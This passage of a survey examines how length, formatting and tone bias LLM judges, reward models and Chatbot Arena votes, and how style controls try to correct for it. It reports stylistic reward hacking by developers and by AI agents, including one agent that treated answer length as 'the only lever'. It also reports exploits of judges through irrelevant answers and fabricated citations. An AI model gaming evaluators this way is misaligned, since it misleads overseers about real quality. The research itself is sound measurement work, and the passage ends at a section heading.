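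AdapAlpaca controls for length only coarsely, since answers of 20 and 190 words fall in the same range. Its references also differ in strength. GPT-4 Turbo's answers of up to 200 words had a win rate of only 20.7% against its usual answers. All six TÜLU 2 models that Hu and colleagues tested scored higher against matched references than against the longer standard ones. A developer could therefore look for the length at which the reference is weakest. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a reference to a given length may change its quality.

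### Assigning the style: RM-Bench

AdapAlpaca still relies on a judge or on voters to decide which answer is better. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on pairs of answers in which the right choice is known. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors and had people check the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and used answer keys and unit tests to find one right and one wrong.

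GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: a concise summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer in Markdown. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy covers the three pairs in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, "Normal" the three in which the styles match, and "Hard" the three in which the wrong answer is more elaborate. Guessing gives 50%, and a reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy in all three groups.

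In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly substituted. The wrong sentence scored 4.66 with an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

Sorting existing pairs into strata can't provide this kind of control. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) divided the answer pairs of RewardBench, an older benchmark, by whether the better answer was the longer one. Two existing length corrections often lowered accuracy when the better answer was longer and raised it when the better answer was shorter. They may have removed a bias or discounted useful content in long answers. The two strata contain different questions, so comparing them doesn't show which. RM-Bench uses the same right and wrong answers throughout,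 and its Normal accuracy shows separately whether a correction has damaged the reward model's ability to tell them apart.

Two later studies show how to interpret the results. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, retrained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, reweighting the training pairs to raise Hard accuracy and lower Easy accuracy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 26 million curated preference pairs, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed. The table compares their results with two from the original RM-Bench study.

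| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original training data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The first model had the highest average accuracy in 2024 but did worse than guessing on Hard pairs. SOLAR shows the reverse pattern and seems to favour plainer answers. That preference is not visible in its average of 64.8%, and it would have looked like a strength on a test made only of Hard pairs.

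Reweighting narrowed Gemma's gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from 45 points to 17, while accuracy on Normal pairs, where styles match, fell by only 1.5 points. The 14-point loss on Easy pairs therefore looks mostly like lost credit for style. The weights were calculated from the model's performance on RM-Bench, so RM-Bench is not an independent test. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

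The new Skywork model improved in all three groups and has a gap of only 4 points. These gains came from training data, with no score adjustment afterwards. They show that a reward model can do well on Hard pairs without losing accuracy on Easy ones.

It is less certain whether such results carry over to training. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with policies that an earlier project had trained on the same preference data. When a reward model had higher Hard accuracy on chat, the corresponding policy's benchmark scores depended less on style. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench accuracy correlated at 0.55 with policy performance (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. This evidence is thin because it comes from only four reward models, and the researchers used Normal accuracy for code but Hard accuracy for the other tasks. Lamparth and colleagues also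 prove that no accuracy score on a fixed set of answers, including RM-Bench's, can guarantee that a correction will work under optimization.

### When a rewrite changes more than style

Rewriting answers into assigned styles can change more than their style. RM-Bench's concise chat answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the detailed plain-text ones with correct content average 351, so the concise versions must drop content as well as padding. In the two detailed styles, the wrong chat answers are also about 16% longer than the right ones, so even Normal pairs don't fully equalize length.

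Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that when they asked a language model to change only the sentiment of a text, it also corrected typos and altered other features. A second rewrite to reverse the change did not restore the original distribution of rewards, so something besides sentiment had changed.

Their solution is to compare the first rewrite with a second rewrite instead of with the original. To measure a reward model's response to Markdown, for example, one would have a language model strip the formatting from an answer and then restore it, and compare the reward model's scores for the two rewritten versions. Both have passed through the rewriter, so side effects such as corrected typos should cancel out on average. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the reward independently of the feature under study. The first condition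 is doubtful for length, since shortening an answer can delete facts that lengthening it won't recover.

Newer tests extend the approach to other features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) covers length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, and for sycophancy it uses one prompt to add the feature and another to remove it. Zhou and colleagues (2026), discussed earlier, edit both answers, weakening a feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one while changing as little else as possible. This produces only the equivalent of Hard pairs, so a judge that had learned to penalize formatting would look robust.

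Formatting rewrites can have side effects too. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses an older set in which GPT-4 added emoji and Markdown, and warns that the rewrites can also rephrase or expand the answer. Soumik's annotators rated the same pairs, which provides a partial check. They only slightly preferred the formatted answers, so better readability or added content can explain only a small part of most judges' preference for them.

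## Chatbot Arena: a growing list of style controls

The judges on Chatbot Arena are the human visitors who ask the questions, and a regression turns their votes into a ranking. The case is relevant to LLM judges because the site's operators later applied their style correction to an LLM judge in the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto. It also provides a long public record of a correction in use on a leaderboard that developers had strong reasons to climb. Willison (2025) noted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment depended on Arena scores by April 2025.

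LMSYS started the site in 2023. In 2025 the project became a company called LMArena, and the site now goes by the name Arena.

### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would be unfair here, because models face different opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that gives each model $m$ a strength $\beta_m$. The log-odds that model A beats model B are the difference between their strengths:

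$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=\beta_A-\beta_B$$

This is a logistic regression, like AlpacaEval's, but with voters in place of the judge and no fixed baseline. For display, Arena multiplies each strength by 400/ln(10), or about 174, and adds a constant. A gap of 400 rating points then means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated model. With a gap of 100 points, that model should win about 64% of the votes.

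The method assumes that one number per model is enough. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for related models. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings implied. They attribute this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ, and the effect was indeed larger when two models' answers were more alike in wording and formatting. Correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact odds between two related models.

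### The four terms of 2024

In August 2024 the operators published their correction in a blog post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. Style control adds four features to the regression: the length of the answer in tokens and its numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature $f$ gets a coefficient $\gamma_f$:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f\gamma_f z_f$$

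The variable $z_f$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $f$ divided by their sum, $(f_A-f_B)/(f_A+f_B)$, and rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 over all votes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between short answers. Before rescaling, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02. The corrected rating uses only the strengths $\beta$, so it predicts how the vote would go if the two answers had the same style.

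AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas all models on Chatbot Arena share one set of coefficients. This makes the truncation attack described earlier much harder, since a developer who cuts its own model's weak answers short can barely change a coefficient that depends on everyone's votes. The drawback is that the correction deducts the same number of points per unit of length from every model, whether the extra length is explanation or padding.

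LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with the Markdown features alone and with length alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. An answer that is one standard deviation longer gains about 43 rating points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in lists adds about 5. The second row shows the effect of omitting a relevant feature. Without a length term, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, because long answers tend to contain lists and the regression attributes part of the effect of length to them.

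The correction moved several well-known models. Models that the votes could not separate share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

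The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, as many users had expected from experience. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the Markdown terms than from the length term, even though length has the larger coefficient. How far a model moves depends not only on the coefficient but also on how much its answers differ from its opponents' in that feature, and on how many other models have similar scores.

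### Quality inside the length coefficient

LMSYS conceded that the analysis is observational and that unobserved confounders may remain. In its example, a model writes out its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right.

Suppose that each standard deviation of length adds 0.2 to an answer's log-odds of winning through real quality, because longer answers on average contain more of what the user needed, and another 0.1 because voters simply like long answers. The regression uses only votes and lengths, so it fits a single coefficient of 0.3. Now take a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its opponents'.

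| Source of the advantage | Log-odds | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 0.2 | 35 |
| Pure preference for length | 0.1 | 17 |
| Removed by style control | 0.3 | 52 |

The model loses 52 points, of which only 17 were bias. If it is otherwise equal to its opponents, it deserved to win 55% of the votes, but the corrected rating puts it at 50%. More votes would not reveal the split, because 0.2 deserved and 0.1 bias predicts exactly the same votes as 0 deserved and 0.3 bias. They would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

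The error can also go the other way. If extra length slightly harms answers (−0.1) but voters like it a good deal (0.3), the fitted coefficient is 0.2. The correction then removes the net gain from padding but does not impose the 17-point loss that the harm warrants, so padding leaves the score unchanged. In the first case, a developer can likewise cut useful explanation from its answers without lowering its score.

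LMSYS announced randomized trials to separate the two parts. Two years later, *What Wins a Vote?* (the study of the French site compar:IA) still named such an experiment as the missing evidence. It did test indirectly whether correcting the ranking improves its agreement with benchmarks that involve no voters, and found no improvement. On all seven capability benchmarks, the ranking corrected for formatting correlated slightly less with the benchmark than the raw ranking did, although no single difference was statistically clear. Adding length and measures of language to the correction lowered the correlation with the broadest benchmark index from 0.72 to 0.64, which again could be chance. Benchmarks of mathematics and code are a narrow measure of what makes a chat answer good, so this is weak evidence of overcorrection. It is also a reason not to judge a correction by whether the new order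 looks right. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from rank 47 to rank 1. The new rank matches most people's expectations, but the benchmark comparison did not include GPT-5.3.

Another result from the French votes suggests that at least part of the effect of formatting is superficial. One standard deviation more bold type went with 30% higher odds of winning in single-turn conversations, but 7% higher odds in conversations of several turns, where voters had more to go on. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

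### Llama 4 and the tone of answers

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the version it published for download was not the one that had collected votes on Chatbot Arena. According to LMArena's statement of 8 April, reposted by Willison (2025), the version on the site was an experimental one that Meta had tuned to please human voters, and Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its policies.

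This is unusually direct evidence that a developer optimized for the votes, since most such claims are inferred from rankings. But it doesn't show which properties of the answers won the votes, or whether the customized answers were worse.

The same month, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the tone of the answers to the regression. They used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each model's side of a conversation into one of five categories, from "very negative" to "very positive". They fitted the regression both with and without the 2024 features.

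| Feature | With length and Markdown | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Voters preferred cheerful answers to neutral ones, but emoji did not make an answer more likely to win once the regression accounted for tone. The length coefficient is more than five times as large as any tone coefficient.

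Under the extended correction, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped relative to the uncorrected ranking, and Claude 3.7, which writes more soberly, rose. Because the baseline is uncorrected, these shifts include the effects of controlling for length and Markdown, which probably account for most of the movement, given the coefficients.

Raw win rates make tone look far more important than the coefficients do. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, or log-odds of 0.56, several times what the coefficients imply. Much of that gap must come from other properties of the models that write cheerfully, such as their strength and answer length. Win rates also show that the right tone depends on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Chen and colleagues suspect that many of these came from users who had asked the model to make fun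 of them. A single coefficient for each tone applies the same adjustment to a requested insult as to a rude reply to a question about taxes.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million battles involving 243 models and found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the scores they chose. Meta privately tested 27 variants in a single month before the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

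Private testing resembles best-of-N selection among models instead of answers, and it can raise a published score in two ways, one of which is luck. If a company tested 27 equally good variants, and random error moved each score by about 6 points, the top-scoring variant would appear about 12 points too high by luck. New votes would then bring its score back down.

Suppose the variants also differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The winner will score about 42 points above the average variant, and about 38 of those points will remain however many new votes are collected, because voters prefer it. Whether it is also a better model depends on why they prefer it. If the variants differ mainly in tone and layout, the company has found the most popular style.

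LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* deals with the first of these effects. It calculates that picking the best of 50 tested models inflates a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive. LMArena also argued that any larger gain has to come from real improvement, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This answers the concern about luck but not the one about style, because it assumes that a model voters prefer is a better model, and LMArena's operators introduced style control because they doubted that assumption.

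The two sides disagree less about data access than their exchange suggests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. They estimated that 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%, a total of 38.6%. LMArena objected to the 8.9% figure and gave 40.9% for open models of both kinds.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from 0 to 70% raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena fairly objected that this is weak evidence about human votes, because Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and 500 fixed questions. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model learned to answer such questions better or picked up a winning style.

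The critics wanted LMArena to ban the withdrawal of scores and limit private variants, for example to three at a time. LMArena kept private testing open to every company and promised to label scores as provisional when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a "preliminary" tag, introduced in September 2025, that stays on a privately tested model until it has received enough votes after its release. The tag helps guard against lucky scores but does not address the influence of style on votes.

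### Defaults, exceptions and new terms

Meanwhile, the main leaderboard showed uncorrected ratings unless a visitor switched style control on. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control became the default view in May 2025. LMArena relaunched its website and announced $100 million in funding the same month. The default does not seem to have included the tone terms, since Huang and colleagues used only the four features from 2024 when they copied Arena's method for their own study in October 2026.

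On 26 August 2025, three months after the change, LMArena made an exception and returned the leaderboard for models with web search to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. It did so because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, and it wanted to study the difference first. Answers based on a web search contain citations and quoted material, so a longer answer may contain more of what the search found. LMArena's decision implies that a style coefficient applies only to a particular kind of task.

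In September 2025 the data company Scale AI opened a rival leaderboard, *SEAL Showdown* (2025), which collects votes inside a chat application. Users there are already talking to one model and occasionally compare its next answer with another model's. The leaderboard controls for length, Markdown, loading time and whether a model was the one already in use. Longer answers won more often here too. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its opponent won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

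Users also tended to prefer the slower answer. Scale AI guesses that they take the delay as a sign of careful thought. The table shows some of the ranks under each control.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
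| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Loading time is also confounded with answer quality. Claude's "thinking" mode is slow because the model reasons before it answers, and Scale AI found that this reasoning helps on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time therefore removes part of what the reasoning contributed, along with any credit for the wait itself. Used alone, this control dropped the thinking version of Opus 4.1 from rank 2 to rank 7, but with the other controls added, the model ranked third. The loading-time term had probably picked up the effects of features missing from the regression, much as lists picked up the effect of length in LMSYS's version. OpenAI's o3 often sent plain text where other models sent Markdown, so it rose four places when Scale AI corrected for formatting alone. Part of its low raw rank came from how its output displayed,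 which has little to do with its ability.

In May 2026, Arena added terms for two new biases. It had begun turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Some earlier battles had also included context. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, and in later rounds the models received the previous answers.

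Other changes removed votes instead of adjusting them. In July 2025 LMArena strengthened two filters. One discards surplus copies of very common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. The other removes conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its name. In September it added a filter for users with abnormal voting patterns.

### Did exploitation move, or did measurement improve?

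A longer list of controls could mean that developers kept finding new features to exploit. It could equally mean that the operators kept noticing preferences that voters had always had. The coefficients alone can't settle this, because they measure what voters reward, and exploitation depends on what models do. The points a model gains from a feature are roughly

$$174\times\gamma_f\times\bar z_f,$$

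where $\bar z_f$ is the average difference between the model's answers and its opponents'. Exploitation has moved if, after a correction for length, developers' models gain fewer points from length and more from some feature that the correction leaves out.

The two terms added in May 2026 are clearly about measurement. They came with a new way of collecting votes, and a developer can't choose which side of the screen its model appears on or which company's model a user talked to before. Scale AI's regression included loading time from the leaderboard's launch, so developers had no earlier correction on that site to evade.

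The dates count against a move from length to tone. When the experimental Llama 4 Maverick appeared, the default ranking still rewarded length in full, so Meta could use both length and cheerfulness and had no need to replace one with the other. A developer who watched the optional style-controlled view might have had a reason to switch, but nobody has shown that one did. Voters had also not lost their taste for long answers, since the coefficient for length was almost the same in April 2025 (0.238) as in August 2024 (0.249). Most likely, voters had liked an upbeat tone for some time and Chen and colleagues were the first on the site to measure that preference.

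Existing data could test that reading. Researchers could label the tone of answers from 2023 and 2024 and fit the same terms to the old votes. If the coefficients match those from 2025, voters already had the preference then. Researchers could also follow each developer's models across May 2025, when the correction became the default, and check whether length and Markdown use declined while tone or other uncorrected features became more pronounced. The search leaderboard offers a comparison, because length has counted toward scores there again since August 2025. Features that increase similarly on both leaderboards probably reflect a general trend rather than an attempt to get around the correction. Even a clear shift wouldn't show whether the answers had improved. Testing that would require showing randomly chosen voters the same content in different styles and having experts check the quality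 of the answers.

Huang and colleagues came closest to observing such optimization. In autumn 2026 they had ten AI agents each train a chat assistant from the same base model, and collected human votes on the results. Each agent then received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" and pushed its model towards longer answers. Another chose checkpoints using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as answer length did.

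Even after style control, eight of the ten assistants gained on a fixed reference model, NVIDIA's own version of the assistant. The largest gain, 172 points, went to an assistant whose median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. If style control had removed the whole effect of length, longer answers alone could not have raised its rating. There may be an innocent explanation. Many of the old answers may have been too short to be useful, so that the longer ones really were better, or the length term may fit ordinary answers but underestimate how much voters dislike very short ones. The assistant's benchmark results barely moved, but benchmarks don't test whether an explanation is complete. Another assistant gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, and a third shortened its answers by two fifths and stayed at the top.

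Across all ten, changes in the corrected rating had no visible relation to changes in benchmark scores (a correlation of −0.19). The style coefficients also differed from Arena's. The coefficient for list items was 0.29 in the first round, compared with 0.03 in LMSYS's data, and the coefficient for bold type fell from 0.22 in the first round to about zero in the second. These estimates rest on only 795 and 1,096 votes, so some of the variation is chance, but coefficients fitted to one set of models and voters may not suit another.

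The study has no comparison group of agents trained on uncorrected ratings, and it did not measure tone or confidence. Adding both would make it a direct test of whether the correction removes reward hacking. If agents trained on corrected ratings gave more cheerful or more confident answers than the comparison group, with no gain in accuracy, the correction would have shifted the reward hacking to tone or confidence.

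## Arena-Hard-Auto: what a style-controlled judge score still measures

Arena-Hard-Auto applies Chatbot Arena's style control to the verdicts of an LLM judge. Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) designed the benchmark to predict a model's Chatbot Arena ranking for about $20, without waiting for votes. They grouped 200,000 prompts from the site into some 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as complexity and a need for technical accuracy. The benchmark consists of 500 prompts, mostly technical problems, that had at least six of these qualities.

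For each prompt, the judge writes its own solution, then compares the model's answer with that of a fixed baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and rates which is better on a five-point scale. It judges every pair once in each order, which gives 1,000 judgments per model, and a Bradley-Terry regression converts these into a win rate against the baseline. Style control adds to the regression the same four style features that LMSYS used for human votes, but fits their coefficients to the judge's verdicts.

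The original judge was the same GPT-4 Turbo preview that AlpacaEval used. In April 2025 LMArena released version 2, with newer judges (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5), 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. Li and colleagues tested style control on the first version.

### How far the ranking moves

LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* (2023), the benchmark's code repository, has leaderboards from November 2024 with and without style control. The baseline's answers averaged 423 tokens.

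| Model | Average tokens | Score, no control | Score, style control | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1,399 | 92.0 | 79.3 | 1 → 4 |
| o1-preview | 1,193 | 90.4 | 81.7 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 691 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 3 → 1 |
| Yi-Lightning | 875 | 81.5 | 66.9 | 7 → 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 567 | 79.3 | 82.2 | 8 → 2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 541 | 60.4 | 65.5 | 21 → 14 |
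| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 354 | 37.9 | 49.7 | 32 → 28 |

Style control moved two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the top places, ahead of OpenAI's two o1 models, whose answers were about three times as long as the baseline's. The scores alone are not enough to tell which ranking is right, because the correction may again have penalized length that made answers more useful.

Li and colleagues support the correction by comparing the judge's ranking of models with one based on human votes, the style-controlled Chatbot Arena ranking for hard English prompts. Each pair of models scores +1 if both rankings confidently put the same model ahead, −1 if they confidently disagree, and 0 if either ranking cannot separate the two. The average agreement was 94.4% without style control on the judge's scores and 98.6% with it.

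Most of that rise probably comes from treating the judge's and the voters' rankings the same way. When Li and colleagues left style control off for both, agreement was also 98.6%, though the rank correlation was slightly lower, at 96.7% compared with 98.6% when it was on for both. High agreement between two corrected rankings also doesn't rule out overcorrection, because if some of the credit given to long explanations was deserved, the same method would have removed it from both.

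### Asking for a better score

Li and colleagues also tried to raise the scores of three models with simple instructions. Each cell gives the score without style control, then the score with it.

| Instruction | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 → 75.5 | 44.5 → 41.7 | 23.1 → 33.2 |
| Give as much detail as possible | 80.0 → 71.2 | 53.5 → 39.8 | 25.6 → 28.9 |
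| Use as much Markdown as possible | 74.5 → 69.3 | 44.9 → 34.9 | 22.0 → 27.9 |
| Never use Markdown | 61.7 → 62.5 | 37.5 → 39.9 | 18.0 → 30.4 |
| Be chatty | 68.2 → 61.5 | 44.3 → 39.5 | 17.1 → 27.3 |

Asking for detailed answers raised all three models' scores without style control, by 9 points for Llama. With style control, no instruction raised a model's score above what it got without added instructions. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the style-controlled score through length or Markdown.

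The table supports that for these instructions, but it also shows the correction subtracting points that Llama never gained from Markdown. Heavy Markdown hardly changed Llama's uncorrected score (44.9 against 44.5) but lowered its corrected score by 7 points. As on Chatbot Arena, the regression adjusts every model's score by the same average effect of Markdown.

The chatty answers show the effect of a feature that the regression omits. Gemini's chatty answers were longer than its usual ones and had slightly less Markdown, and its corrected score fell by 14 points. The judge may have given lower scores for the chatty manner, or the answers may have been worse. Either way, the score still depends on more than the model's underlying ability, and a developer who trained a model against it could try far more variations than the four instructions.

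### A wrong fact costs less than a sarcastic tone

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined what the judge rewards by changing Arena-Hard-Auto's instructions so that the judge graded each answer on five criteria as well as giving an overall preference. Most of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with different fine-tuning. Averaged over four judges, a model's overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with its style grade, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

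These correlations do not prove that style decided the verdicts. The judge gave all the grades, so a good overall impression may have raised the style grade. The correlation with correctness is also high, but it is based on the judge's own correctness grades, which may be wrong.

In a second, more direct experiment, Feuer and colleagues changed every answer from the top-scoring fine-tuned model in one respect and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers again.

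| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model with a score of 40 would fall to about 35 if every answer contained a serious error, and to below 2 if every answer were sarcastic. To introduce an error, the researchers would, for example, change a claim that a condition always holds to say that it never does. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because sarcasm affects a whole answer and an error only one sentence, and few users want sarcasm. GPT-4o mini was also a small model, even by 2024 standards. Still, a reader who relies on a wrong fact is worse off than one who puts up with sarcasm.

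Style control would mainly offset the score lost to compression, because compression shortens the answers. Sarcasm and factual errors can be added without changing length or Markdown, so sarcasm would still lower the corrected score far more than errors would.

### Judge preference and measured ability

To compare judge scores with a more objective measure, Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark). It contains 152,380 items from 19 existing tests, all with known answers, and reports separate results for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to evaluate three fine-tuned models before and after DPO, the preference training described earlier.

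| Model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu + DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie + DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat + DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

DPO raised the judge's score for all three models and lowered world knowledge for all three, by 1.0 to 1.8 points with a margin of error of about 0.5 on each score. Safety improved, clearly so only for Magpie, and the changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. The ranking across models is more striking. Magpie with DPO had a judge score more than nine times that of Tulu without DPO, although Tulu did better on all three objective measures. (The difference in instruction following is close to the margin of error.)

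Feuer and colleagues call the pattern stylistic reward hacking and describe the winning model's answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. Style control would remove some of the credit for verbosity, but it has no term for the other two traits.

The pattern in leading models is similar but less certain. Across eight of them, Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9.

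The paper's summary claim that judge preferences do not correlate with knowledge, safety or instruction following is stronger than its data support. The correlations with objective benchmarks are positive, and in the DPO experiment safety rose along with the judge's score. An answer can also become clearer or more useful while the model does worse on a knowledge test. The experiment does show that a large gain in judge score can accompany a loss of knowledge. Feuer and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons with style-controlled scores, so it is unknown how much of the mismatch style control would remove.

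### What subtraction cannot add

Style control cannot repair every flaw in the judge's scores, because it only reanalyzes verdicts the judge has already given. If the judge overlooked an error, like the wrong square root mentioned earlier, people can find it only with another source, such as an answer key or human labels.

Even errors that the judge notices may count for too little. Suppose a judge's log-odds of preferring an answer are

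$$0.2\,C+0.6\,T+0.3\,L,$$

where $C$ is the answer's advantage in correctness, $T$ its advantage in tone and $L$ its extra length, each in standard deviations. A perfect length correction removes the last term and leaves $0.2\,C+0.6\,T$. An improvement in tone then still pays three times as much as an equal improvement in correctness. These weights are invented, though Feuer and colleagues' rewriting experiment suggests that the 2024 judges leaned in this direction.

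Two studies show that judge scores can still be exploited after length or style control. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval. In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), Yang, Hooi and colleagues found that restyling answers without changing their meaning raised judges' scores, and that style control barely reduced the gain.

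Newer judges recognize correct answers more reliably, at least on factual questions. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B on pairs of answers, one known to be correct, after a language model had made the wrong answer more attractive and the right one less so. The judges still chose correctly in 91% to 98% of cases when the wrong answer had professional formatting and the right one was plain text, and in 92% to 99% when the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one hesitant.

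Fabricated citations were much more effective. When the wrong answer cited invented studies, Claude chose correctly in 79% of cases, gpt-oss in 71% and Gemma in 51%, which is about the rate of guessing. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain this, because the citation and certainty tests both drew their questions from TruthfulQA. Warning the judges about such cues raised the three figures to 91%, 83% and 75%. Style control would not have helped, since it has no term for citations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied seven cues that can shift a judge's score, including claims that other reviewers liked the answer. Style control measures only one of them, length.

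### Why a coefficient may not suit another judge

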